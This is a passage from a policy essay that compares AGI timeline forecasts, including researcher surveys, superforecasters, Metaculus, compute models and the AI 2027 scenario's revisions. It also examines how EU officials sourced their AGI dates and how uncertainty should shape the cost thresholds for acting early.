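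The database also contains only predictions that someone chose to publish, and it counts a survey of many researchers as one entry. So it is good evidence that published dates were unreliable, but weaker evidence of what researchers as a whole believed. Armstrong and Sotala sensibly attributed the unreliability to a lack of feedback. People become good at judgements when they quickly find out whether they were right, and nobody predicting AGI gets that feedback. They added that people are much better at estimating how long hard work will take than how long an insight will take. They gave a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, as one example of an insight nobody could date.

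### Surveys of AI researchers

A survey can include people who haven't chosen to publish a forecast, although they can still decline to answer. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest such survey, conducted in autumn 2023 with 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. For each milestone, respondents gave three pairs of a year and the probability of reaching the milestone by then. The survey team fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

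On the average curve, machines had a 10 percent chance by 2027, and a 50 percent chance by 2047, of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. A year earlier, the 50 percent date had been 2060, almost unchanged from 2061 in the first survey of the series six years before that. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported that first survey, which had 352 respondents.

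The way Grace and colleagues asked the question affected the forecasts as much as anything that had happened in AI. They gave half the respondents a probability and asked for a year, and those answers put even odds 17 years away. They gave the other half a year and asked for a probability, and those answers put even odds 34 years away. The 2047 date combines the two equally, and nobody knows which version is more accurate.

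The date for full automation of labour, 2116, is even stranger, because it refers to the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, which sounds nearly the same as doing every task. Sarma and colleagues suggest that the later date allows time for economic deployment, but the question included the instruction "think feasibility, not adoption", which some respondents may have ignored. Grace and colleagues mention another possibility, that respondents had just been thinking about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and the details made automation seem harder.

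The change in forecasts between 2022 and 2023 also suggests that these long-range dates have little firm basis. The dates for 32 specific tasks moved earlier by an average of one year, while the date for doing every task moved earlier by 13 years and the date for automating every occupation by 48.

All these answers are from 2023, and some can now be checked. The respondents thought AI would take 22 years to prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals, and 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. The second forecast gave even odds of success by 2050. In 2026 an OpenAI system solved the Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, in 88 hours. The Riemann hypothesis was proved in November, also with AI.

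A forecast of even odds by 2050 still leaves some chance of success by 2026, so one early result doesn't refute it. But the respondents also got the order wrong. They expected a robot to be able to install the wiring in a new house after 17 years, a decade before AI solved a problem like these, and robots still can't do it. That makes it hard to correct the 2047 date for the survey's error in mathematics, because cutting every date by the same factor would also bring forward the date for robots wiring houses, and nothing that has happened supports that.

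### Superforecasters and expert panels

Superforecasters made their reputations in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites research showing that they stay accurate for several years, so their success isn't just luck. A 2022 tournament gave some evidence on whether this skill extends to AI. In it, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and specialists about threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of 172 questions.

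Both groups badly underestimated AI, the superforecasters more so. The table shows the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
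| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four results are hardly independent, since better language models raised all of them. They are also not enough to conclude that the experts understood AI better. On climate technology, where progress was slow, experts were again more optimistic than superforecasters, but this time they were less accurate. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Perhaps experts expect more technological progress than superforecasters do, which would make them more accurate only when progress is fast. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

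Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that assumed current trends would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat the rule. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the rule was hard to beat partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen.

The institute now runs a standing panel of AI experts, economists and superforecasters, and its spring 2026 round is the closest thing to an update of the 2023 survey. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers collected from 20 April to 11 May. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The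 median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming they did agree by then, the median forecast date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

The "if" is easy to lose. Half of 80 percent is 40 percent, so the experts' answers imply only about a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050. They gave 2065 as the date by which AGI would have a 75 percent chance of arriving, on the same condition, so their unconditional date for even odds would be somewhere around 2057. (This is rough, because it combines the medians of separate answers.)

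The panel's answers also depend on the question. By the same arithmetic, the experts gave AGI about a 20 percent chance by 2039. *Introducing LEAP* quotes a summary of the first round, in 2025, in which the average expert gave a 23 percent chance that by 2030 AI would outcompete any human software engineer, write novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and develop cures for cancer by itself. A reader argued that the institute had misreported those answers. If the institute reported them correctly, the experts thought a more impressive kind of AI was about as likely by 2030 as AGI was by 2039.

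The panel's short-range forecasts have so far underestimated the pace of AI progress. In spring 2026 the median expert expected the best time horizon at an 80 percent success rate to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at just over 3 hours. In an earlier round, described in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted a score of 33 percent on a benchmark of very hard programming problems by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent on one set of the benchmark's problems soon after that survey closed. The problems change over time, so later scores could be lower.

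Superforecasters seem to have learned from 2022. They were once more sceptical than the experts, but in 2026 they gave a slightly earlier date for AGI and expected eight-hour time horizons by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did. All these answers predate the summer's and autumn's results in mathematics and METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic, so the next round may be quite different.

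### Forecasting platforms and open contests

On a forecasting platform such as Metaculus, anyone can give a probability for a question, and the site combines the forecasts and scores people when the answer is known. People can revise their forecasts whenever they like, so a platform responds to news much faster than a survey run every few years. It also attracts people who are interested in the subject, and people interested in AGI tend to expect it sooner than others do.

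In February 2026, about 2,000 Metaculus forecasters gave a 25 percent chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50 percent chance by 2033, according to the forum post *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*. The post isn't fully reliable, since it misquotes the 2023 researcher survey as giving 2040. But the 2033 date is consistent with Sarma and colleagues, who say the central estimates from prediction markets, where people bet money on the outcome, fall in the 2030s.

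An open contest run by the AI Digest gives a better idea of how accurately such crowds forecast, because the outcomes are now known. In it, 421 people, most of them early in AI careers, forecast what would happen by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
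| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

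This is a good record on benchmarks, though a little less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI's o3 model raised the best FrontierMath score from 2 percent to 24 percent while people could still enter the contest. The crowd did worse on AI's effects in the world. Its members had very short timelines, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, yet the crowd still underestimated the labs' revenue by nearly half.

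Many people underestimated scores on Cybench because they thought labs would avoid advertising how well their models could hack, and others hadn't looked at the trend.

### Models of computing power and trend lines

A third approach is to build a model. Most models start from effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. The forecaster estimates how fast effective compute will grow and how much of it a milestone would require, then calculates when that amount will be reached. The growth is fairly predictable, but the amount required is mostly a guess.

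*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, shows one way to make that guess less arbitrary. It forecasts when there will be an "automated coder", AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. An earlier version of the model based its forecast on METR's time horizons. But nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite number would be enough, and people disagree about whether the growth in time horizons will speed up. The August 2026 version gives most weight to "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a lab's engineers, because it is clearer what uplift an automated coder would bring.

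In its simplest form, the model assumes that the extra speed (uplift minus 1) doubles at a steady rate. If uplift is now *u*, the target is *U* and the doubling time is *d*, the wait is

*d* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, put present uplift at 2, the target at 20 and the doubling time at 5 months. The extra speed (uplift minus 1) then has to grow 19-fold, which takes about 4.2 doublings or 21 months, so an automated coder would arrive in about May 2028. If present uplift were 1.2, the top of the range METR found in its trial with newer AI tools, the wait would be almost 33 months. If uplift were 2 but the doubling time were 3.5 months, roughly what Anthropic's staff surveys suggest after a correction for one unusually strong model, the wait would be 15 months.

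The results therefore depend a good deal on the inputs, and some of the most important inputs are lab employees' impressions of their own speed. The full model combines uplift with estimates based on time horizons and on AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo got nearly the same answer from all three, which made him slightly more confident. But he had chosen the inputs to all three himself, and the project's members acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards results they already believed.

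Extending a trend line is simpler, and the results of the 2022 tournament suggest that forecasters should take the method seriously. But it cannot predict a change in the trend, and in 2026 METR's time horizons grew much faster than their earlier trend.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

The best-known independent forecast is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025. It describes the next few years almost month by month. In its scenario, a fictional American company automates its programming early in 2027, uses AI to speed up its research, and has superintelligence by the end of the year.

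The group's most likely year was 2027, and their medians were somewhat later, though both critics and admirers have treated 2027 as the date the group expected. Eli Lifland, one of the group, said on AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's overall timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. The group's model at the time gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but Lifland's own median was 2030 because he distrusted the model.

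The scenario's detail made it easy to grade. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), a self-assessment published early that year, compared how fast each quantity had moved with the scenario and found that real progress was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. Another way of averaging the same predictions gave 75 percent. The scenario ends 33 months after publication, so at 65 percent of the pace the same events would take about 51 months, until mid-2029.

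OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion the scenario predicted. Scores on SWE-Bench Verified were well below the prediction, at 74.5 percent in mid-2025 instead of 85 percent. The leading company was at most two months ahead of its competitors, while the scenario predicted a lead of three to nine months. Progress on time horizons was either exactly on schedule or a third slower than predicted. The result depends on whether progress is compared with the group's original graph, which contained an error, or with the corrected model.

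By August the group estimated the pace at 70 to 90 percent. It also admitted that the section on mid-2026 was clearly wrong on some points. China had not merged its AI projects into one, and the American labs' security was probably worse than the scenario assumed.

The group has revised its dates several times, sometimes to earlier and sometimes to later. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) contains the April 2026 change, and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) contains the November one.

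| Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2027 the most likely year for AGI; medians somewhat later |
| Early 2026 | Full automation of coding: median 2029 (Kokotajlo), early 2030s (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder: Kokotajlo's median moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier again; Kokotajlo gives a superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance before 2029 |
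| November 2026 | All members think a superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 |

A "superhuman AI researcher" is AI good enough that a company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The group's members also give chances ranging from 35 to 65 percent that before 2028 AI will be able to automate all white-collar work. The group's recent forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, so a pause that delayed these dates wouldn't count against the forecasts.

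The November change came mainly from METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. The group calculated that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times faster than it would otherwise have been, which is five months ahead of the original scenario. Extending trends from there gives dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that this surprised them greatly. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had implied a probability below 4 percent for a speed-up that large by November. They responded partly by keeping only the model runs that matched METR's estimate, and the median among those runs was February 2027. But runs that improbable have unusual settings, and their later forecasts may be wrong even if they are right about November. The group has started looking for the model's mistake but hasn't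 settled on one.

METR's estimate might also be too high. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3. In that case, AI would be speeding up progress by about a quarter, which is within the range Greenblatt had expected for 2026. The case for the November revision would then be much weaker.

### The spread in late 2026

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind in the same month. Earlier in the year, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

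His main reason is AI's progress in mathematics. In 2024 models could solve almost no problems in a high-school competition, and two years later one solved a Millennium Prize problem. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI research needs these abilities much less. Mathematicians want to understand things, while a lab mainly wants to know which recipe trains a better model, so trying thousands of combinations of known ideas is far more useful in AI research.

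That is a good point about what the labs want, but it leaves out how hard results are to check. A computer can verify a finished proof with little computation, while an idea for training a model may need an expensive experiment and may still fail at a larger scale. In Greenblatt's trials earlier in the year, models did much worse on AI research than on software, which is consistent with this difference.

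Ege Erdil has longer timelines. In Patel's podcast episode *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he gave about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert. His median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo, the other guest, put the chance of such an explosion above 50 percent. They disagree mostly about whether AI could keep making research more efficient with a fixed supply of computing power or progress would soon stall without more chips and data. Erdil now works at Google DeepMind, so his forecast is no longer strictly independent.

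| Forecaster | When | Target | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 50% by 2047 |
| Metaculus | February 2026 | AGI | 50% by 2033 |
| Expert panel | Spring 2026 | AGI, as most of the panel judges it | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
| Superforecasters on the same panel | Spring 2026 | The same | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, without a slowdown |
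| Patel | November 2026 | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano's forecast is near the early end of the range. He gives a one in three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow a government within a year if nobody slows down, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

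Some of the spread comes from the different targets, but forecasters with similar targets are still more than fifteen years apart. The forecasts with early dates are also less independent than they look. Patel and the AI Futures Project both rely on METR's assessment of Anthropic, and Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, helped Patel research his essay. But the latest dates in the table all come from surveys that closed before the autumn, by groups that had already been underestimating AI.

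### Why accuracy on benchmarks doesn't carry over to AGI

Readers deciding which AGI forecasters to trust can compare their records only on other questions, mostly benchmarks, because AGI will arrive at most once and no forecast of its arrival has yet come true. A weather forecaster, by contrast, predicts rain hundreds of times a year, so anyone can easily check whether it rains on about 70 percent of the days given a 70 percent chance.

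Those records are of little help in judging AGI dates. In the contest to forecast 2025, Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI after 2030 did slightly better than people who expected it by then, but the difference could easily be chance. In the 2022 tournament, people's short-range accuracy was likewise unrelated to how much long-run risk of catastrophe they predicted.

A date for AGI combines an estimate of how fast test scores will rise with an estimate of how high they would have to be, and on which tests, before AI could do most people's work. Two forecasters might both expect models to go from 40 to 90 percent on a programming benchmark within two years, but disagree about what that score would mean. One thinks a model that reached it could replace a programmer, while the other thinks programmers mostly do things the benchmark leaves out, such as finding out what a client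 really wants. If the score reaches 90 percent on time, both will have predicted it correctly, but the result won't show which of them is right about AGI. According to Epoch AI, Lifland and Erdil disagreed in much this way.

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic would be when AI solved Millennium Prize problems. AI has now done so, which could mean that AGI is close or that mathematics was a worse warning sign than it seemed. Aaronson has no patience with people who keep choosing the second explanation and naming a new milestone each time. He is right that people who name a milestone in advance should change their minds somewhat when it is reached. But the second explanation is sometimes reasonable. This autumn's models still fell short of the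 standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, and few people in 2006 would have expected both results in the same year.

The most useful tests are questions on which forecasters with short and long AI timelines disagree. For example, Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil expects that year to bring AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

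## How far the argument depends on the labs' dates

Independent forecasts are public and mostly free, but officials who want a date for AGI don't always use them. The best-documented example is from 20 May 2025, when Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told a conference on the EU budget that officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning only around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year," she said.

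### The source of "next year"

In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025), von der Leyen was discussing the EU's budget, not AI rules. She complained that the EU commits 90 percent of its budget years in advance and keeps less than 4 percent flexible. AI was her first example of a change that nobody had planned for, followed by floods and heatwaves. Right after the forecast, she said that nobody could yet know where innovation would have taken Europe by the time the next budget ends.

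The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, asked the Commission for the evidence behind the forecast. The Commission took about three months to answer, according to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025). It cited scientific literature and named four people: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal who won the Turing Award for his work on AI.

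The campaigners then complained to the European Ombudsman that ChatGPT had generated at least one link in the reply, as RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT* reports. The Commission said that people always oversee its use of AI. But if officials used a chatbot to find references, they may have found some of those listed only after being asked, and the speechwriter may not have read them in May.

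In a letter on 10 November 2025, 73 scientists asked von der Leyen to withdraw the statement, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). A week later the letter had more than 200 signatures. The blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025) reproduces the passage that calls the executives' claims "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology". The passage names Amodei, Huang and Altman but omits Bengio, which makes the Commission's evidence look more commercial than it was.

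Still, the date probably came from a company. Amodei's remark that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" is the closest match among the lab estimates published by then. If that was the source, the Commission replaced "could" with "expect", as Anthropic had done in its own blog post.

A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission was "not predicting human-level AI next year", only saying that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. The spokesperson added that planning means "preparing for different scenarios". The reply is a fair summary of von der Leyen's argument about the budget but a generous reading of her sentence about AI.

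The "next year" in her statement is now almost over. The letter called the statement "unscientific and inaccurate", and "unscientific" has held up better than "inaccurate". This year's results in mathematics and software make it hard to deny that AI has approached human reasoning in some fields, though it hasn't matched people in general. The Commission's forecast was too vague to be clearly right or wrong. It turned out reasonably well, but that doesn't justify the method, because an official who repeats executives' dates without checking them will repeat the bad ones too.

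She didn't need the date to justify keeping some money uncommitted. Even the 2023 survey of AI researchers, with its late median, gave a 10 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, before the next EU budget begins.

In September 2026 von der Leyen relied on company leaders again, this time to support slowing down. *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that she told the European Parliament that the heads of the most advanced companies thought "it is time to slow down" on self-improving models, and that if the developers believed this, so should Europe. Altman and Musk had backed Amodei's call to slow down, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had publicly opposed it the day before the speech.

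A company's warning about its own product is usually better evidence than its promises. But the European Commission no longer has to rely on either. It can now enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models and require developers to hand over information, so it could ask for the measurements that alarmed them.

### Where other documents get their dates

The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025), published a month before the budget speech, says that the next generation of frontier models is "expected to unlock a leap in capabilities", towards AGI that matches human capabilities. It doesn't say who expects this or when the leap would come. The plan has a footnote for the number of AI start-ups in Europe but none for this claim, which matters far more to its argument. The next paragraphs propose "gigafactories", data centres with more than 100,000 advanced processors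 each, compared with up to 25,000 in the largest supercomputers in the EU's existing AI programme. A new fund would aim to raise €20 billion for up to five gigafactories.

The RAND report by Negele and colleagues quotes both the speech and the Action Plan, but only to show that politicians now take early AGI seriously. It bases its own estimate of 2030 to 2040, "or potentially earlier", on surveys of experts, forecasting platforms and quantitative models, and then checks whether a shortage of computing power, data or better algorithms would make early AGI implausible. Its case for preparing now also depends less on the date than most, because it requires only that AGI could plausibly arrive within two decades. If so, the report argues, governments should already allow for it in their investments and foreign policy.

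It is harder to tell how far Sucha's policy brief, which gives democracies until 2030, depends on the labs' dates. Its abstract refers only to the "potential emergence" of AGI and names no forecaster, though abstracts rarely do. The brief urges haste on the grounds that AI improves exponentially while democracies legislate at their usual speed, and that private companies control 85 to 90 percent of AI's computing resources and talent. Neither reason depends on AGI arriving in 2030, but the deadline does need some forecast of that kind to support it.

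| Document | What it asks for | Date | Source of the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's essay, 2026 | A body to test frontier models | AGI "a few short years away" | His own view, as head of a lab |
| von der Leyen's speech, 2025 | A more flexible EU budget | 2026 | Three company heads, Bengio and scientific literature |
| European Commission's Action Plan, 2025 | AI gigafactories | The "next generation" of models | None |
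| Sucha, 2025 | €5 billion a year of public investment, among other measures | A window from 2025 to 2030 | None in the abstract |
| Negele and colleagues, 2025 | An EU plan to prepare for AGI | 2030 to 2040, or earlier | Surveys, forecasting platforms and models |
| Bommasani and colleagues, 2025 | Transparency and incident reporting | None | None needed |

This is a small sample, but the two official EU documents used the dates with the weakest support to argue about spending. The documents that call for rules on AI either come from someone inside the industry or depend less on the date.

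### Changing only the date

We can test how much the decisive-window argument depends on the labs' dates by substituting other dates and keeping its other three premises fixed. Here, "the next few years" means 2027 to 2029.

The labs' dates put AGI in 2027 or 2028. If institutions then lose most of their power, and choices made beforehand persist, the strong conclusion follows and this is the last chance. But there is hardly time to use it. A law that takes three years to draft, pass and put into effect would take effect at the end of 2029, and a treaty that takes six years would do so at the end of 2032. That leaves only what a company or a head of government can do within months, such as securing model weights, delaying a release or issuing an emergency order. An early date therefore makes the present less decisive, because it removes many of the best feasible choices. The labs' dates give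 the strongest reason for urgency but little support for ambitious programmes like Sucha's, which would need most of a decade to work.

Now suppose AGI arrives around 2035. A law that fails in 2028 could pass in 2031 and still be in force four years before AGI, so most legislation would have another good chance after the next few years. Slow measures are the exception. A treaty that takes six years to conclude would have to be under way by 2029, and a regulator that wants staff with ten years' experience of inspecting AI companies by 2035 would already need to be hiring.

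If AGI arrives around 2045, the argument fails, because at least three more elections would take place before even the slowest of these measures had to begin. The next few years might still be important, but for a reason other than AGI.

| AGI arrives | Are the next few years the last chance? | Are they an unusually good chance? |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2028 | Yes, if the other premises hold, but only for fast measures | Yes |
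| 2030s | Only for slow measures such as treaties | Yes |
| 2040s | No | Not because of AGI |

Real forecasts are spreads rather than single dates, and a late median still leaves some chance of an early arrival. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 40 percent chance that institutions lose most of their power when AGI arrives, and a 50 percent chance that, if they do, choices made earlier persist anyway. Both numbers are invented. The chance that the next few years are the last chance is then

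P(AGI by the end of 2029) × 0.4 × 0.5

If Anthropic's statement to the White House is read as an 80 percent chance by January 2029, the result is at least 16 percent. In February 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25 percent chance by 2029, which makes the result 5 percent. The 2023 survey gave a 10 percent chance by 2027, which makes it a little over 2 percent.

The choice of forecast changes the result by a factor of about seven, but even someone certain of AGI by 2029 would get only 20 percent. Defenders of the strong version spend most of their effort on the date, but on these numbers they could gain more by showing that institutions would lose their power.

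The date the argument should use also depends on what is supposed to close the window. If power shifts to the labs once they automate their own research, the relevant date is when they do so, which could come years before AI can do most office work. Someone could then consistently expect AGI in the 2030s and believe that the window closes in 2028. Erdil wouldn't accept this, because he doubts that automated research would get far without more chips and data.

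A reader who distrusts company executives can find equally early dates from the AI Futures Project, where nobody is trying to sell shares in a lab. However, the project's latest revision relied mainly on METR's assessment of Anthropic, which used the company's own data. The early dates therefore still depend heavily on what labs measure and choose to disclose, even though they no longer depend much on what lab leaders say.

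### Reasons to act early that need no date

The California report by Bommasani and colleagues mentions AGI, but its argument does not depend on when AGI will arrive. It says AGI "looms large as an uncertain variable" and notes that experts disagree about how to define it, when it might arrive and whether anyone can build it. The report argues for acting early because initial design choices create "enduring path dependencies", as they did with the internet, and because governments should use policy windows while they are open.

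Those windows close for ordinary political reasons. President Biden's executive order on AI, signed in October 2023, lasted less than fifteen months before his successor rescinded it. That window closed because of an election, not an advance in AI. The form of a measure also matters, because a president can cancel an executive order on the first day in office, while repealing a statute takes a majority in the legislature.

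Some dangers also exist already. The cyberattacks that worried Amodei in 2026 require only existing models, and nobody can take back published weights, whatever happens in 2030. A requirement to report serious incidents is useful as soon as they start to occur.

People who reject predictions of AGI altogether can also see AI governance as urgent. Shrishak and Birhane (2025), who criticise the Commission in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, point out that the EU wants to triple its data-centre capacity within five to seven years. Data centres used 22 percent of Ireland's electricity in 2024, and 48 percent of the electricity in the area around Dublin in 2023. A government can easily decide where a data centre goes and how it gets its power before construction starts, but it will rarely tear one down afterwards. This example of early choices persisting would be just as strong if the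 computers inside never became more capable than they are today.

These arguments are sound, but they support only the weak version of the window. Most of them also applied in 2023 and will probably still apply in 2032, so they are reasons to start soon but not to think that 2027 to 2029 is special. They also favour different measures than short timelines do. Someone worried about AGI in 2028 might put nearly all their effort into securing model weights and slowing the labs, while someone relying on the California report would build up reporting, outside testing and protection for whistleblowers.

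### When a forecast changes the date

A prediction of AGI can affect when AGI arrives, because investors, engineers and governments act on it. Social scientists call this reflexivity. The Action Plan, for example, states an expectation of AGI without a source and, a few paragraphs later, proposes spending billions on processors so that Europe can lead "the next wave of advanced AI models". If the spending produces better models, AGI will arrive sooner than it otherwise would have.

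A prediction that AGI is near can bring it nearer by attracting investment. Suppose AGI needs 100 units of research and the labs together do 10 units a year, so AGI is ten years away. A lab leader predicts it in five years, and investors respond by doubling the labs' funding. If twice the money buys twice the research, AGI arrives in five years as predicted, but it would have taken ten without the prediction. If twice the money speeds up research by only 40 percent, AGI takes about seven years. The prediction is then wrong, but it has still brought AGI forward by about three years.

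Nobody has measured how large this effect is. Investors also respond to revenue and to what the models can do, and they might have spent almost as much if every lab leader had kept quiet about AGI. Europe's contribution is probably small so far, since Negele and colleagues put its share of the world's AI computing infrastructure at 5 percent. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) reports that by September 2026 von der Leyen was saying Europe didn't need to develop frontier AI itself to benefit from it most. The labs' forecasts also haven't simply fulfilled themselves, since Anthropic's earliest date for powerful AI kept moving later even as money poured into the industry.

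Forecasts can also delay what they predict, because if enough people believe that dangerous AI is two years away, they may try to stop it. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. They evidently think the pace of AI is partly a matter of choice. Forecasts of short timelines can thus make AI arrive earlier or later, depending on whether investors or regulators react more strongly.

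An obvious objection is that if the labs' forecasts are accurate, it hardly matters why. A builder who says a house will be ready in June has a good deal of control over whether it is, but the buyers should still book the removal van for June. Similarly, a government that will face AGI in 2028 has to be ready by 2028, even if AGI would have taken until 2033 without the predictions.

The objection is right about preparation. Reflexivity gives no reason to think that the labs' dates are too early, and to the extent that labs control the pace, it gives some reason to trust those dates. That control is limited, though. A lab can buy more chips, but it can't be sure of coming up with an idea that nobody has had yet, and projects often run late even when the people doing them know exactly how.

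Unlike the buyers, a legislature can change the date. It can subsidise or restrict data centres, and it can require tests that take six months. "AGI by 2028" usually means "AGI by 2028 if nobody slows it down", and that depends partly on the legislators reading the forecast. An official who treats 2028 as a fixed deadline and funds gigafactories to avoid being left behind helps make AGI by that date more likely.

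## What to do when the date is uncertain and can be moved

Officials can decide how to prepare for AGI without settling when it will arrive. Suppose a measure costs 1 unit and would prevent 20 units of loss if AGI came within five years, but would do nothing otherwise. If *p* is the chance of AGI within five years, the expected benefit is 20*p*, so the measure is worth its cost when *p* is above 1/20, or 5 percent. A measure that prevents the same loss but costs 8 units is worth it only when *p* is above 8/20, or 40 percent.

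Most forecasts pass the 5 percent test. Researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 10 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027. Anthropic's statement to the White House suggests a chance of perhaps 80 percent by January 2029. A sceptic who divided that by ten would still get 8 percent.

Forecasters disagree about whether the chance of AGI by 2031 reaches the 40 percent threshold. The AI Futures Project's estimate is well above it, while the expert panel's is well below, at about 20 percent even by 2039. Metaculus forecasters gave 25 percent by 2029 and 50 percent by 2033, and a straight line between those points gives about 38 percent for 2031, just under the threshold. So cheap measures are still justified if the labs' dates are quite doubtful, but the case for expensive ones depends on whose forecast is right.

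### What the simple calculation leaves out

The 20 units are the loss the measure prevents, not the total loss AGI might cause. If the measure works only half the time, it prevents 10 units on average, and both thresholds double to 10 and 80 percent.

The threshold also depends on what the measure does if AGI comes late. If the 8-unit measure also prevents 5 units of loss in that case, the condition becomes 20*p* + 5(1 − *p*) > 8, and the threshold falls from 40 to 20 percent. If it does 4 units of harm in that case, perhaps by driving small companies out of the market, the threshold rises to 50 percent.

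Governments can also wait. Suppose *p* is 50 percent, so that adopting the 8-unit measure today is worth 10 − 8 = 2 units. If a year's wait would reveal whether AGI was coming, the government could adopt the measure only if it was. If the measure could still prevent 16 of the 20 units by then, waiting would be worth 0.5 × (16 − 8) = 4 units, which is better than acting today. If it could prevent only 10, waiting would be worth just 1 unit. In practice a year rarely settles the question, so waiting is less attractive than in this example.

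A more basic objection, raised by Sarma and colleagues, is that people who take this reasoning to extremes can defend any extra spending on safety by pointing to a remote catastrophe. For example, if a catastrophe would cost a million units, lowering its chance by one in 100,000 saves 10 units on average, which justifies a measure that costs 8. But nobody can tell that reduction from one in ten million, which would make the measure a waste. The measure might also slightly raise the chance of some other catastrophe, and the calculation would have to include that.

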